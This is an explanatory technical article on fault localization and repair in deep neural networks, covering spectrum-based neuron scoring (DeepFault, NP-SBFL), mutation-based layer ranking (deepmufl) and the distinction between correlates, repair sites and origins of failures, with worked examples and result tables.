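# Fault localization in deep neural networks: finding and repairing the neurons, weights and training data behind failures

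## What fault localization finds in a program, and what changes for a trained network

Fault localization is the step in debugging that finds which part of a program made it produce a wrong output. Automated methods usually rank all the parts by how likely each is to contain the fault, and a programmer or repair tool starts at the top of the list. In 2019 software engineers began to apply the idea to deep neural networks, which recognise images or process text using thousands to billions of numbers set by training. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) ranked the neurons of image classifiers in this way. Other researchers have since ranked single weights, training examples and lines of training code, usually to remove the failure by changing the top-ranked items.

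In a program, a fault is a piece of code that someone got wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network contains anything similar, so this section starts with programs, where the terms are clear.

### Ranking the lines of a program

*Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) explains the technique with a thirteen-line program that prints the median of three numbers, a, b and c.

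```
 1   read a, b, c
 2   m = c
 3   if b < c:
 4       if a < b:
 5           m = b
 6       else if a < c:
 7           m = b      <- faulty: this should be m = a
 8   else:
 9       if a > b:
10           m = b
11       else if a > c:
12           m = a
13   print m
```

The program passes five of its six tests. On the sixth, with the numbers 2, 1 and 3, it prints 1 when the answer is 2. The tool records which lines each test ran, and the resulting counts for a line make up its spectrum. Tarantula uses the spectrum to compute a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1 for the line. The score rises with the share of failing tests that ran the line and falls with the share of passing tests that did.

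| Line | Failing tests that ran it | Passing tests that ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |
| 1, 2, 3, 13 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 |
| all others | 0 of 1 | 0 to 2 of 5 | 0 |

The programmer looks at line 7 first and finds the fault there. One passing test also ran that line. With the numbers 3, 3 and 5, line 7 sets m to b when it should set it to a, but a and b are both 3, so the output is still correct. A cruder method that clears every line run by a passing test would leave no suspects here. Jones and Harrold designed their score to tolerate such coincidences.

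Lines 4 and 6 also score above 0.5, although they are correct, because they lie on the way to line 7. Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) explains why such a ranking cannot separate faulty lines from correct ones. Comparing a fixed set of runs turns up anomalies, which are good places to start looking, but showing that an anomaly caused the failure requires altering it and seeing the failure go away in a new run. Zeller adds that a cause need not be an error, since calling something an error requires a standard of correctness, such as a formal specification.

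### From a ranking to a patch

Automated program repair starts from the ranking. The Debugging Book, an interactive textbook, works through the procedure on almost the same program. The repair tool makes 39 altered copies, or mutants, of the faulty program. In each copy it picks a line at random, favouring suspicious ones, and deletes it, replaces it, or inserts another statement beside it. The new statements come from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that code missing or wrong in one place is probably written correctly in another. In this program, the missing instruction, m = a, already appears on line 12. The tool then runs every test on every copy. Tests that passed before the change count for 99% of a copy's score and the failing ones for 1%, because a patch that breaks working behaviour is worse than no patch. The tool keeps the best copies, mutates them again, and repeats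 the process until a copy passes every test. Finally, it removes unnecessary statements.

The passing tests matter because the single failure is easy to fix on its own. A program that always returns its first number gives the right answer on 2, 1 and 3 but fails about two thirds of all tests. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg, their early repair tool for C programs, and concede that even a large set of tests is only a partial specification. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

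Le Goues and colleagues also point out that any defect has infinitely many possible fixes. In the thirteen-line program, a programmer could leave line 7 alone and insert "if b < a < c, set m to a" just before the print statement. The program would then be correct on every input, although line 7 would still be faulty. Zeller gives the example of programmers who do this deliberately because the fault is in someone else's library and the owner refuses to change it.

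### What a network consists of

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small classifiers to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each request consists of eight numbers, such as the dose a tumour should get and the dose the spinal cord may get, and the network either sends the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist.

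These networks have two layers of 16 neurons each between the eight inputs and the single output score. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own, and applies a simple function to the sum, which in these networks keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and it goes to every neuron in the next layer. The first layer has 144 adjustable weights and constants, the second has 272 and the output has 17, for a total of 433. Large language models have billions and a more complicated structure.

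Training sets these numbers. The developer assembles a training set, which pairs inputs with their correct answers, and chooses a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Most of the smallest of these networks, which have 433 numbers each, went through 40,000 such steps, with 1,024 requests in each step.

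### What the analogy loses

Eniser and colleagues apply the method to neural networks by using neurons in place of lines of code. A neuron counts as active on an input when its activation exceeds a threshold set by the tester. For each neuron, the tester counts the correct and incorrect outputs when it was active and when it was not. These counts give the neuron a spectrum in the same form as a line's.

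A network's activation records have the same form as a program's coverage records, but they are weaker evidence about a failure. Line 5 of the small program played no part in the failure, because it did not run. In a network, almost every neuron contributes to almost every output, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) notes, and behaviour changes because the activations take different values. With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron with an activation of 0.4 is recorded as inactive, but its 0.4 still feeds the next layer. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, call the comparison of neurons with statements inaccurate for this reason, and also because the activations in a layer rise and fall together, so a single neuron is not an independent unit of computation. They prefer to treat the whole layer as the unit. An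 activation of exactly zero is close to a line that did not run, since it adds nothing to the next layer, but this applies only to networks whose neurons can output zero, and only if the threshold is zero.

The second loss is that the parts no longer have correct values. Anyone who knows the purpose of the program can say that line 7 should read m = a, but no weight has a value that it should have in that sense. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, a method for repairing networks by changing weights, attribute this difference to how the two are made: engineers write code from a specification, while a network is shaped by data. Weights can still reveal faults. Nusrat and Nusrat gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the written protocol for screening requests and the raw weights of 18 networks with planted flaws. With no data and no way to run code, it correctly named the broken rule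 in 16 of them. It was much less reliable at recognising sound networks, clearing only two of five without being pressed for an answer. The networks were tiny, and the protocol had four exact rules. The model identified how a network as a whole departed from the protocol, which many different settings of the weights would satisfy equally well.

One wrong output from the thirteen-line program is enough to show that it contains a defect, but a wrong output from a trained network may not be. Sohn and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, until it stopped improving. The best version classified 72.49% of the test images correctly and got the rest wrong. They leave open whether a network that misbehaves can be said to contain a fault. They write that such misclassifications are anticipated and that they use the word "fault"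 for convenience. They make an exception for mistakes that a person made, such as choosing the wrong type of layer. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, likewise hold that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the reason that no model can guarantee complete accuracy.

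This seems right for scattered errors on hard inputs, but it is less persuasive when the failures share a pattern, as when a classifier mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs. A developer then has good reason to want that behaviour gone, whatever its cause is called. Sohn and colleagues built their method for such cases. It follows the intuition behind Tarantula and looks for weights with more influence on the failing inputs and less on the passing ones.

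### Where the fault might be

The cause of a pattern of failures may lie in several places. The most direct place to look is the trained network's neurons and weights. Another is the training set, which may contain wrong labels or too few examples of some kind. A third is the training program, meaning the code and settings that a developer wrote to build and train the network. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) stresses that even when the code that builds a network is free of bugs, the network may still misbehave because of a badly chosen training setting or an unrepresentative training set. Morovati and colleagues add a fourth place, the software framework on which the training program runs.

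Of all these, the training program is the most like ordinary software. Morovati and colleagues reproduce a script that a developer posted on Stack Overflow, complaining of bad performance. The developer chose the wrong loss function and evaluation metric, two arguments near the end of the script, and both can be replaced with better ones.

Repair methods divide along similar lines. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) separates data-driven repair, in which developers retrain a network on an enlarged training set, from model-internal repair, in which they change selected weights. Model-internal repair commonly has two phases, according to *RepTran* (2026), which applies it to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The method first selects neurons or weights, then searches for better values. This is the same procedure as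 for the thirteen-line program, except that it adjusts numbers instead of statements.

### Correlate, repair site and origin

Someone who reports locating a fault in a network may mean any of three things. A component is a *correlate* of a failure if its activity goes along with the failure, and a *repair site* if changing it removes the failure. The *origin* is whatever caused the failure. In the small program, line 7 is all three, which is why programmers usually don't need to distinguish them. But line 6 is only a correlate, and the spot just before the print statement is a repair site but not the origin.

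In a trained network, the correlate of a failure, the place to repair it and its origin can more easily be different things. Suppose that a classifier of animal photographs has a neuron that responds to blur. Blurred photographs are hard to classify, so the neuron is active on most of the failures and few of the successes, and fault localization ranks it first. When an experimenter holds its activation at zero and runs the failing photographs again, the classifier still gets them wrong, so the neuron is only a correlate. Raising a few weights that feed the "dog" output corrects most of the blurred dogs. Those weights are a repair site, although they worked well enough on sharp photographs. The origin is the training set, which contained hardly any blurred dogs.

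Counting activations on passing and failing inputs is enough to show that a component correlates with a failure. Showing that it is a repair site requires changing it and rerunning the inputs, including some that weren't used to choose the change. Establishing the failure's origin requires changing the training, for example by adding images of blurred dogs to the training set, retraining from scratch and checking whether the failure still appears. Alternatively, researchers can plant a failure themselves so that they know its origin.

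Nusrat and Nusrat did the latter. One of their rules concerned the dose to the lower jaw, and for some networks they arranged the training requests so that a request broke this rule only when it also broke another one. A network could then score perfectly in training while ignoring the jaw dose, and go wrong on requests where the jaw dose was the only problem. That failure is known to come from the training set. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the 16 networks it had diagnosed by changing a median of three numbers in each, without changing any data. Further training on correctly labelled requests also repaired every network, but it changed nearly all the numbers. The same failure could therefore be repaired at two or more very different sites, and neither site shows where the failure came from.

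Something similar happens with training programs, where there is a faulty line to find. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) scored four tools against the recorded fix for each faulty program, then scored them again with equivalent fixes also counted as correct. Every tool's measured accuracy went up, in some cases a good deal, because a tool marked wrong the first time had sometimes pointed to a different place where a repair would have worked.

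Eniser and colleagues accurately describe suspiciousness scores as a way of deriving correlations between a neuron's behaviour and the pattern of failures. Within a page, they also describe the neurons with the highest scores as probably defective or "undertrained", with weights that need further calibration. The counts alone cannot support that second claim, because a neuron that responds to blur would get the same high score.

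## Scoring neurons by how often they are active when the network fails

DeepFault first builds a spectrum for each neuron, which counts the network's failures and successes when the neuron is active and when it is inactive. Eniser and colleagues do this only for the hidden layers between input and output, because the input neurons just hold the image's pixels and the output neurons mostly add up what the previous layer delivers. They analyze each category separately, since images of the same digit or object tend to activate similar neurons.

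A formula then turns each spectrum into a suspiciousness score, and the method selects the k highest-scoring neurons, where the tester chooses k. If scores tie, it selects neurons closer to the output first. Eniser and colleagues look for a group because many neurons contribute to a network's output, so identifying a single defective one would have limited value.

### Three formulas that disagree

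DeepFault can use any of three formulas from program debugging: Tarantula, which picked out line 7 of the median program; Ochiai, named after the author of a 1957 study of where sole-like fishes live around Japan; and D*, the most recent. Let F and P be the numbers of failing and passing inputs, and let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing inputs on which the neuron is active.

```
Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)
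Ochiai    = f / √(F × (f + p))
D*        = f³ / (p + (F − f))
```

The denominator of D* counts the inputs the network got right with the neuron active and the inputs it got wrong with the neuron inactive. The exponent can vary, and Eniser and colleagues used 3.

Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 test inputs wrong. Neuron A is active on 16 of the failures and 40 of the successes. Neuron B is active on only six inputs, four of them failures. The table adds two extreme neurons for comparison.

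| Neuron | Active on failures (of 20) | Active on successes (of 80) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 93 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| Active on every input | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100 |
| Active on a single failure | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active on failures with how often it is active on successes. B is active on 20% of the failures and 2.5% of the successes, and A on 80% and 50%, so Tarantula ranks B well above A. Ochiai and D* also give weight to the number of failures on which a neuron is active, which favors A, because A is active on 16 of the 20 failures and B on only 4. Which neuron is more suspicious depends on what the developer wants to know. B's activity is a good warning sign, but B can't have contributed much to most of the failures, because it was inactive during them.

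Each approach scores some extreme neurons too highly. Tarantula gives the highest possible score to a neuron that was active only once, by coincidence on a failing input. D* ranks first the neuron that is active on every input, although its activity carries no information about failure.

Experimenters can check such rankings in programs by planting a fault. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) reports that Ochiai put the faulty statement first in 49% of the 1,720 cases where that statement belonged to the main connected group of suspicious statements. It did so in 3% of the 164 cases where the statement lay in a smaller fragment. The best predictor of success was how many statements shared the faulty one's spectrum, since any formula based on the spectrum alone gives them all the same score. Eniser and colleagues had no planted fault in their networks, so they had to judge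 their rankings indirectly.

### The threshold problem

All of these counts depend on the threshold above which a neuron is considered active. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 0.6 on every failure and about 0.4 on every success. With a threshold of 0.5, it is active on all the failures and none of the successes, so its Tarantula score is 1.00. With a threshold of 0.3, it is always active and scores 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, it is never active, and the formula divides zero by zero.

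Eniser and colleagues call their threshold "predefined" and report no value for it. Choosing one is harder for their networks because a neuron with a negative input sum still outputs 1% of that sum, so its output is almost never exactly zero. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* criticises DeepFault's threshold as arbitrary. Its own networks use neurons that output zero for negative sums, and it treats any activation above zero as active. This cutoff is more natural, but it counts a faint activation as much as a strong one.

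A score can also use the size of the activation, not just whether the neuron was active. For ordinary programs, *Simple Fault Localization using Execution Traces* (2025) recommends recording how many times each line ran, which improves the ranking over recording only whether it ran. For transformers, *RepTran* compares the mean and variance of each neuron's activation on inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. The variance can reveal a neuron whose average activation is the same in both groups but varies more when the network fails. This method needs no threshold, but the score still measures only the association between activity and failure.

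### Exciting the suspicious neurons

To test their rankings, Eniser and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and altered them to make the suspicious neurons more active, leaving the network's weights unchanged. For each image, they computed how fast the activation of each of the k selected neurons would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. They averaged these gradients over the neurons, multiplied the average by a step size and added the result to the image, changing no pixel by more than 10% of its range.

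The experimenters used three networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits and three trained on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had 150 or 160 hidden neurons and classified 95% to 96.6% of test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 networks were larger and classified 70% to 76% correctly. Each result for a formula comes from 100 altered images, ten per category. As a control, the experimenters also raised the activity of randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in similar proportions to the suspicious ones, and produced 500 images in five runs.

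The network classified every image correctly before the alteration, so lower accuracy in this table means the alteration caused more errors. Each alteration targeted ten neurons.

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
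| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

Tarantula and Ochiai beat random selection by a statistically significant margin on all six networks and for every k. D* did so only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was no better than random, and in the last row of the table its images caused fewer errors than the control. Eniser and colleagues point out that on one CIFAR-10 network D* selected mostly neurons in the early hidden layers, which have less influence on the final decision. Another possible reason is that the altered CIFAR-10 images raised the activation of only 65% to 81% of the neurons D* had selected, compared with 94% to 96% of those Tarantula had selected. D*'s high scores for neurons that are nearly always active may also contribute, but nobody tested this.

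### What the experiment supports

The experiment shows that raising the activations of these neurons by altering the image causes the network to misclassify images it previously got right. It does not show that the neurons caused the original failures, because the images behind those failures were used only to count how often each neuron was active. Eniser and colleagues take the result as evidence that the weights of the selected neurons are insufficiently trained, but neither the counts nor the altered images support that claim.

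A healthy neuron could produce the same results. Suppose a neuron responds to the horizontal bar at the top of a 7. Among images of the digit 1, it is active mainly on the few with a long stroke at the top, which the network misclassifies as 7, so its score for the category "1" is high. When the experimenter takes a clean 1 and brightens the pixels that raise this neuron's activation, the 1 gains a bar and the network classifies it as 7, even though the neuron detected bars correctly throughout. If the neuron also responds to several unrelated features, as many do, its score is even harder to interpret.

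Raising the randomly chosen neurons in the control group also caused many errors. On MNIST, raising a single random neuron brought accuracy down to between 39% and 59%. The top-ranked neuron was usually worse, at between 10% and 30%, although on one network the D* choice did no more damage than the random one. With ten random neurons, accuracy was between 75% and 87%, probably because unrelated neurons pull the pixels in different directions and their gradients partly cancel in the average. Eniser and colleagues observed that suspicious neurons tend to rise together. MNIST images built to raise Ochiai's top neuron also raised 90% of its top ten. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from how alike the selected neurons are rather than how well they are trained.

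A more direct test would lower the suspicious neurons' activations on the images the network originally got wrong and check whether its answers become correct. This needs no new images. Another test would be to repair the neurons, which Eniser and colleagues left to future work.

Others have since based repair on spectrum scores, with poor results. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets under the same conditions. One method, GenMuNN, ranks weights by spectrum analysis and then mutates the suspicious ones, as program repair tools do with suspicious lines of code. It corrected some test errors on MNIST, the simplest dataset, but none on the other four. You and colleagues note that GenMuNN strictly limits how far it changes the weights, which is also why it introduced almost no new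 errors. The lack of corrections may therefore be due as much to the search as to the ranking.

### Scoring chains of neurons

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a variant, NP-SBFL, because a neuron acts through the neurons it feeds. NP-SBFL first selects the neurons that mattered for the network's decision on each input, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the network's score for the category it chose and divides that score among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed (its activation times the connecting weight). If one neuron contributed 3 and another 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the score. The technique then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer down to the input, so the shares in every layer add up to the original score.

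In each layer, NP-SBFL selects the smallest group of neurons that together hold more than 70% of that score as critical. It then collects the usual four counts, taking these critical neurons into account, and applies Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel. Finally, it links the top k neurons of each layer into a path. Barinel is the share of failures among the inputs on which the neuron was active, which would be 0.29 for neuron A and 0.67 for neuron B.

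NP-SBFL also alters the images differently. Raising one neuron's activation can switch off another neuron on the same path, so the method works through the layers in order and adds a term to the objective to keep the earlier neurons active.

The altered images caused more errors than DeepFault's. With Tarantula and 50 neurons, the three CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified between 21% and 34% of them, compared with 49% to 86% of the images made with DeepFault. The main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault at its best. This rate appears to be the share of misclassified images on which the selected neurons were active, averaged over all networks and values of k. It doesn't count faults found. On one MNIST network, DeepFault with Tarantula scores 99.9% by this measure, although the network misclassified only 43% of its images.

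The comparison has two weaknesses. On MNIST, NP-SBFL altered the images about twice as much as DeepFault did, with a largest pixel change of about 47 on a scale of 255 against 25, and bigger changes cause more errors whichever neurons they target. The comparison also had no control with random neurons, which matters because DeepFault performed far worse in this rerun than in the original experiment. Altering images to raise the activation of ten neurons chosen by Tarantula left accuracy on the three MNIST networks at 57%, 72% and 80%, whereas Eniser and colleagues had measured 23%, 40% and 13%. The new figures are not far from those for random neurons in the original. The networks had the same layer sizes, but the rerun used more than 9,000 images for each MNIST network instead of 100, and neurons that output zero for negative sums. It is unclear whether DeepFault's choices would still have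 beaten random ones under these conditions.

### Spectrum scores since 2025

The old formulas remain in use for ordinary code. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) lists Tarantula, Ochiai and D* as representative. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (2025) passes suspiciousness scores for individual statements to a language model, which then writes the patch.

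Some researchers now apply the scores to the behaviour of systems built on neural networks, as observed from outside. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes, treated each cube like a line of code, and counted how many failed and successful attempts to pick up an object passed through it. They then gave each unseen attempt the score of the most suspicious cube it visited.

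Kanwal and colleagues compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts, measuring how well each ranked failed attempts above successful ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best two reached 0.704, Tarantula 0.655 and Ochiai only 0.471. The table of neurons above points to a possible reason for Ochiai's low score. More than half of the attempts failed, and Ochiai then gives a high score to any cube that every attempt crosses, such as one near the starting position, so all attempts look about equally risky. With large cubes, Tarantula came first for three of the four models, but with small ones it fell to between tenth and sixteenth place. This is consistent with its tendency to overrate rare events, since only one or two attempts will have crossed many of the small cubes. Kanwal and colleagues do not claim to have found causes. They write that a cube is not a faulty element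 and that their results concern telling failures from successes.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies the idea to teams of language model agents. It runs the same task repeatedly, records which agents acted and what they did, and ranks agents and actions with its own formula. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed team runs, it attributed failures better than 12 other methods.

Recent work on language models ranks neurons in other ways. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) looks for "buggy neurons" in models that write code by multiplying a neuron's input by the gradient of the model's output, which estimates the neuron's influence without counting how often it is active. *H-Neurons* (2025) is closer to DeepFault. It identifies neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, when the model states something false as fact. Neurons selected on simple questions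 also predicted hallucination on specialised subjects and on questions about things that don't exist. These predictions are correlations, like suspiciousness scores, so *H-Neurons* also alters the neurons' activations to learn how they affect the model's behaviour.

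## Changing a network on purpose to find its faulty layer

Mutation-based fault localization makes many mutants of a network, each with one small change, and records which test results change. A part is suspicious if changing it affects the results of failing tests more than those of passing ones. Spectrum scores, by contrast, come from observing which neurons were active when the unmodified network failed. Mutation-based localization began with ordinary programs. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to trained networks with a tool called deepmufl, which ranks whole layers by how suspicious they are.

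### Two reasons to suspect a line

The tool can use either of two methods from program debugging, MUSE and Metallaxis. Moon, Kim and colleagues designed MUSE in *Ask the Mutants*, assuming that changing a faulty line will sometimes correct it, while changing a correct line can only break it. In their example, a function should store the larger of two numbers, but its first line stores −x instead of x, and two of five tests fail. Every test runs that line, so Ochiai scores it below two correct lines. MUSE tries two mutants of each line, and one mutant of the first line restores x. Both failing tests then pass, so MUSE ranks that line first.

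Moon and colleagues checked the assumption on 14 faulty versions of five C programs. On average, a mutant of a faulty statement made 12.9 failing tests pass, compared with 0.7 for a mutant of a correct statement. MUSE ranked the faulty statement first in seven of the 14. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and Le Traon (2016) later cautioned that researchers had assessed MUSE and Metallaxis only on simple faults seeded by hand.

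*Metallaxis-FL*, by Papadakis and Le Traon, treats the unknown fault as another mutant and assumes that mutants of the same line affect the same tests. If a mutant changes the output mainly on tests that the program already fails, it resembles the fault, and its line becomes suspicious even if the mutant corrects nothing.

### What deepmufl changes and how it scores the result

The tool starts with a trained network and a set of inputs with known answers. It runs the network and sorts the inputs into passing and failing tests. Then it applies 79 kinds of change, one at a time:

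- It adds 1 to a neuron's weights, subtracts 1, doubles them or halves them, and does the same to the neuron's constant.
- It replaces the activation function, which is the simple function a neuron applies to its sum.
- In convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, it also changes the size of the grid or the length of its steps.
- It deletes or duplicates whole layers of the basic type, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before.

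The changes are fixed, so running the tool twice on one network gives the same ranking. It never retrains a mutant.

Users can count a result as changed only when it goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, or whenever the output differs at all. For a classifier, the choice matters only on failing tests, where one wrong category may replace another. If the network predicts a number, the tool treats two outputs as equal when they differ by no more than 0.001, unless the user sets another threshold.

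Let F and P again be the numbers of failing and passing tests, and f and p now be the numbers of each that a mutant changes. Ghanbari and colleagues use two formulas, SBI and Ochiai, with Metallaxis and one with MUSE.

```
Metallaxis with SBI     = highest value of  f / (f + p)
Metallaxis with Ochiai  = highest value of  f / √(F × (f + p))
MUSE                    = average value of  f/F − α × p/P
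```

The highest or average value is taken over all mutants of a layer. MUSE always uses the rule that counts only changes between right and wrong. Breaking a program is easier than fixing it, and MUSE's weight α compensates for this. Moon and colleagues add up the corrected and the broken tests over all mutants and choose α so that the two terms have the same average.

Suppose a network fails 20 tests and passes 80. A mutant of layer X corrects 10 of the failing tests and breaks 5 of the passing ones. A mutant of layer Y corrects 18 and breaks 72. With one mutant per layer, the scores are as follows.

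| Mutated layer | Failing tests changed (of 20) | Passing tests changed (of 80) | SBI | Ochiai | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Y | 18 | 72 | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.41 |

Under Ochiai, layer X scores 10/√(20 × 15) = 0.58 and layer Y scores 18/√(20 × 90) = 0.42. For MUSE, the two mutants together correct 28 tests and break 77, so α is (28/20) × (80/77), or about 1.45. Layer X then scores 0.5 − 1.45 × 0.0625 = 0.41. Ghanbari and colleagues instead define α from the mutants of a single layer, which, taken literally, gives any layer with only one mutant a score of zero.

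Layer Y's mutant corrects more failures, but it changes the results of 90% of the failing tests and 90% of the passing ones, so it doesn't show what sets the failures apart. The mutated network would be right on only 26 of the 100 tests.

A layer's score is the highest score among its mutants, so a single mutant can decide it. Under SBI, a mutant that changes one failing test and no passing test gets the maximum score of 1, just as Tarantula gave its maximum to a neuron active on a single failure. Layers with more neurons have more mutants, so they are more likely to get this score by coincidence.

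Ghanbari and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that predicts, from three edge lengths, whether a mold will produce a proper triangle. It has two layers of two neurons each and gets only two of six test cases right. Its output layer uses a function that turns negative sums into zero, whereas a classifier's output layer normally uses softmax, which converts the sums into probabilities. No mutant of the first layer changes the result of a failing test, so that layer scores 0. Replacing the output layer's function with softmax changes the results of three of the four failing tests and neither passing test, so the output layer scores 1. After the developer makes the same replacement in the training script and retrains, the new network gets four of the six right.

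### Results on 109 bugs from Stack Overflow

To evaluate deepmufl, Ghanbari and colleagues collected 109 faulty training scripts, nearly all from a search of 8,412 Stack Overflow posts, and paired each with a fix from an answer. They kept only bugs in the network's design, such as a wrong activation function or a missing layer. A trained network no longer contains the learning rate or the data preparation steps, so deepmufl cannot find faults in them. They counted a bug as found if deepmufl ranked one of its faulty layers first.

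The deepmufl study compared the tool with four others that look for known warning signs. Neuralint checks the script against rules without running it, DeepLocalize and DeepDiagnosis monitor numerical values during training, and UMLAUT combines both approaches.

| Method | Wrong activation function (80 bugs) | Other design bugs (29) | All (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepmufl, MUSE | 41 | 12 | 53 |
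| deepmufl, Ochiai, right/wrong changes | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| deepmufl, SBI, right/wrong changes | 31 | 11 | 42 |
| deepmufl, Ochiai, any change | 29 | 8 | 37 |
| deepmufl, SBI, any change | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| DeepLocalize | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| UMLAUT | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Neuralint | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Metallaxis worked better when it counted only changes between right and wrong, rather than any change, whichever formula it used. MUSE found 21 bugs that none of the four other tools found. One was in a network that had to predict both positive and negative numbers but whose output layer could not produce negative ones. Training looked normal, so the monitoring tools had no warning sign. Together, all the methods found 87 of the 109 bugs, and Ghanbari and colleagues recommend combining them.

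It is hard to tell how far 53 out of 109 exceeds chance. The network with the negative numbers had only two layers, so a random pick would be right half the time. The faulty layer would be harder to guess in the larger networks in the collection. Ghanbari and colleagues did not compare deepmufl with random picks, or with the rule of always blaming the output layer, which might do well on a collection made up mostly of activation function bugs.

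### What the mutants cost

Moon and colleagues generated about 20,700 mutants for each faulty C program. Testing them took five hours on ten machines, while the spectrum formulas took several minutes on one. Kim, An and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* that the developer has to spend time testing mutants after the fault has already appeared.

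For the 109 networks, deepmufl took an average of 1,040 seconds after training. Ghanbari and colleagues then tested random samples of the mutants, with at least one from every layer, and counted the bugs that MUSE still ranked first.

| Share of mutants tested | Bugs ranked first by MUSE | Average time after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53 | 1,040 s |
| 75% | 51 | 806 s |
| 50% | 49 | 563 s |
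| 25% | 42 | 341 s |

Testing half the mutants cuts the time by 46% and loses four of the 53 bugs. Including the time to train the network, the total falls from about 2,190 to 1,710 seconds, or 22%. Neuralint takes about three seconds because it trains nothing.

Mutating the training program would take far longer, because every mutant has to be trained. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that spent over 123 hours on mutants of one small digit classifier. Researchers do this mainly when they need benchmarks with known faults. Ghanbari and colleagues considered such mutants for deepmufl because they could also expose bad training settings and data, but rejected them as too slow and too dependent on the randomness of training.

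Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, used eight small image classifiers to test two alternatives to choosing mutants at random. Mutating groups of neurons with similar weights together cut the running time by about 70%, but it distorted the mutation score, a measure of how many mutants the tests detect, by 27% on average. Testing one mutant from each group of similar ones cut the time by 35%, with an error of about 2% in the score. Lyons and Ghanbari did not measure whether the faulty layer still ranks first.

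### Why a sensitive layer may not be the faulty one

Because deepmufl changes the network and reruns the tests, it gives stronger evidence than a spectrum does. If a mutant of layer X corrects ten failures, changing that layer can repair those failures. The rule that counts any change in a failing test's output supports a weaker conclusion. Under that rule, a mutant counts even if it turns a wrong "cat" into an equally wrong "horse", which shows only that the output depends on that layer, as it normally does on every layer.

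The effect of changing a layer depends partly on the size of its weights. Adding 1 to weights of about 0.05 overwhelms them, while adding 1 to weights of about 5 changes them by a fifth. The first change will disturb far more tests, whether or not either layer is specified correctly. A badly specified layer can also be insensitive to a change. If all its neurons output zero on every input, halving their weights leaves the outputs at zero and changes no test results. Other changes, such as replacing the activation function, might still reveal the problem.

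Training also makes networks harder to compare with programs. A wrong statement in a program doesn't change the other statements, but a wrong activation function in one layer affects the weights that training gives every other layer. Correcting the function after training doesn't readjust those weights, so Ghanbari and colleagues tell developers to retrain even when a mutant contains the right fix. MUSE's assumption that changing the faulty part corrects more failures than changing a correct part is therefore less likely to hold for a network. Moon and colleagues tested this assumption on programs, but Ghanbari and colleagues report no such test for layers.

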